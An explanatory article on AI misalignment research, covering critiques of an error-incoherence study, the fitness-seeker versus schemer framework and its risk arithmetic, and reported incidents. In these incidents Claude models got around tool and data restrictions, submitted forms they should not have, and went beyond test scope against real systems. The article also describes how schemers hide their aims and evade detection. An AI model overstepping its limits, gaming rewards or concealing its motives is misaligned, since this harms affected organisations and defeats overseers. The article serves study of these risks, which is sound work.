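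### Criticism of the study

Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence". A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while a nearly perfect model could count as almost entirely incoherent if its few errors were scattered. Critics said the measure was therefore a poor guide to whether a model can reason consistently or carry out a plan. One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested something like "error consistency across samples" instead. The team revised its blog post to clarify that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number.

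Critics also objected that wrong answers to exam questions show a lack of ability, whereas the fear about misaligned AI is that a system able to do what people want will do something else. The study included safety questions, but its open-ended ones had no single correct answer from which to measure bias. The study therefore provides limited evidence about hidden goals, as Hägele and colleagues partly acknowledge in their list of limitations.

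Another objection was that differences between long and short attempts could come from the questions rather than the model. For some questions, a short argument may support only one answer while a long argument can support several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whatever the model. The link between length and scattered errors is well supported, but it is less certain that long reasoning causes them, because equal accuracy in the two groups does not rule out this explanation.

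Critics and the researchers disagreed most sharply about what the results imply for much more capable systems. AI companies are working hard to make models complete long tasks, and critics argued that this must make the models more coherent. One of the researchers replied that companies are trying to reduce total error, which doesn't particularly favor either bias or variance in the error that remains. This researcher also thought measured trends were a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. A colleague conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The models tested date from mid-2025, so researchers could check whether the trend has held since.

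Even if the balance has shifted towards scattered errors, they are not necessarily less harmful. Copies of a model that fail in different ways are less likely to work towards the same bad outcome, and trying again will often correct a random mistake, but neither helps much if a single attempt can delete a company's only copy of its records.

### Different motives with the same score

One argument for worrying more about learned behaviour is that a high score does not fully determine what a model has learned. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes training as a process of selection, in which patterns inside a model gain influence if they lead to rewarded actions. The paper uses "motivation" to mean a pattern that favours actions the model expects to lead to some result. Like Shah and colleagues' "goal", the term describes the model's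 choices without implying that it has desires.

Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing 100 tests, five of which reject correct code. Models with quite different goals could earn the same reward.

| Motive | Tests passed | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers intend | 95 | Writes correct code |
| Earn reward, or otherwise be selected | 100 | Looks for ways to score well, honest or not |
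| Achieve a long-term aim that requires power | 100 | Cooperates until it can safely stop |
| A mixture of habits that suited the training | 100 | Depends on the habits |

Mallen and Shlegeris call the second kind of model a fitness-seeker and the third a schemer. A schemer passes the tests only because passing makes it more likely to be deployed, and deployment would give it a chance to pursue its real aim.

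The five faulty tests are a specification error. They put the intended motive at a disadvantage but don't determine which of the other three motives the model acquires. If the developers correct the tests, all four models score 100. Better rewards therefore make the intended motive more likely without ruling out the others. The same underspecification allowed the cow classifier to use either the animal or the ground.

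Which motive emerges also depends on what training tends to produce before reward is taken into account. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both prior probability and new evidence. Some considerations favour schemers, since many long-term aims would lead a model to cooperate during training. Others favour fitness-seekers, since a schemer has to work out each time that earning reward serves its aim, and training may remove reasoning that doesn't affect the score. Acting from habit is faster still, but habits may fail on unfamiliar tasks.

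Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations against each other. Mallen and Shlegeris add that real models don't earn the maximum reward, partly because they never try some of the ways to cheat. They also say that what a model learned from human text still shapes its behaviour. Their approach works less well when an early accident of training affects everything that follows, or when a model's motives change as it reasons about them.

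### Seeking reward or hiding a longer aim

Schemers and fitness-seekers correspond roughly to the two sides of the dispute. A schemer's long-term aim is one that nobody specified, while a fitness-seeker does most of its harm through gaps between what developers measure and what they want. (The match is imperfect, because a model also has to learn to seek reward.)

Mallen compares the two in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, two essays from 2026 published by an AI safety organisation. Mallen considers fitness-seekers "notably safer" than schemers, for several reasons:

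- **They want less.** Developers could cheaply give a model a high score, whereas a schemer's aim may require control of the world's resources.
- **Their aims conflict.** A copy that wants a high score for its own task gains nothing by protecting another copy, and might report it for a reward. Schemers that share a long-term aim have reason to cooperate.
- **They are easier to notice.** A model that wants reward now can't wait years for a better opportunity, so developers will probably see it cheat while the stakes are low.

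Developers could use the last difference to run what Mallen calls an honest test. They would offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting, and would actually give the reward if the model did it. A reward-seeker should accept even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, whereas a schemer should refuse because retraining could remove its long-term aim.

However, Mallen also thinks fitness-seekers are more likely to arise, so which kind causes more expected harm depends on how much more likely they are. As a hypothetical example, suppose a future model has a 40% chance of being a fitness-seeker and a 5% chance of being a schemer, and that fitness-seekers would lead to catastrophe 1% of the time and schemers 20% of the time. Fitness-seekers would then add 0.4 percentage points to the risk and schemers would add 1, so schemers would be the greater danger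 despite being less likely.

Greater capability could reverse this. If a much more powerful fitness-seeker led to catastrophe 10% of the time and a much more powerful schemer 50% of the time, their contributions to the risk would be 4 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. Mallen expects the safety advantage of fitness-seekers to shrink. For a system able to seize control of its own reward, doing so might be more reliable than depending on people to keep providing it, even if the system's aim is modest.

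Fitness-seekers could also contribute to a catastrophe before they are that powerful. If developers rely on them for safety research, their work may look sound where someone can check it but be careless elsewhere. Someone who wants to misuse a model could get its cooperation by promising it a reward. And during long use, one copy might adopt a more ambitious aim and pass it to others through shared notes or memory. A specification error would then have led to the kind of behaviour that the other side fears.

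Attempts to remove fitness-seekers may make matters worse, because retraining a model until it passes developers' tests may make it better at hiding its fitness-seeking instead of making it behave well. Mallen describes a model whose main goal is to remain in use, and which would therefore refuse the reward in an honest test. Its horizon is initially shorter than a schemer's, but developers would find it nearly as hard to detect.

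This argument concerns idealised systems, and Mallen says that much of it may be wrong. Real models are likely to have mixed motives. The visible failures of today's models mostly look like attempts to complete a task or score well. The argument is still a reason to expect that these failures will understate the danger from learned aims, since a schemer would try to leave no visible evidence of its aims. But the absence of such evidence can't show that schemers exist.

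### One incident, several explanations

People can disagree about what kind of error led to a model's actions even when they have a full record of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October 2026 and earlier in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In some it submitted a form it should not have, and in others it got around a restriction on data or on one of its tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

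According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around obstacles instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as instructed. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures.

That makes the cases look like specification errors in the instructions. The reward could also have been misspecified, if training gave Claude credit for finishing tasks and no penalty for ignoring restrictions. Or the cause may have been a learned correlation, if the rewards were sound but Claude learned to persist past faults, such as broken links, and then treated deliberate restrictions the same way. These explanations are compatible, and choosing between the last two would require knowing what happened in training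 when Claude met a restriction it should have respected.

Rewriting the instructions and running the tasks again would not isolate a single cause. If Claude then stopped at the restrictions, the unclear wording was part of the cause. But a careful person might have stopped even with the original wording, so what Claude had learned would also be part of the cause. Capability contributed in either case, because a weaker model with the same instructions and persistence would often have got stuck.

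The same disagreement is possible about the earlier security tests, in which Claude models broke into real systems after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

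Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a later case. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for its tests, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. A mistaken belief that it had no internet access can't explain this, although unclear instructions about the scope still might.

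Some precautions work even when the cause of a model's misbehaviour is unknown. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. The classifier can stop an attempt it detects, whether the model misunderstood its instructions or had an aim of its own.
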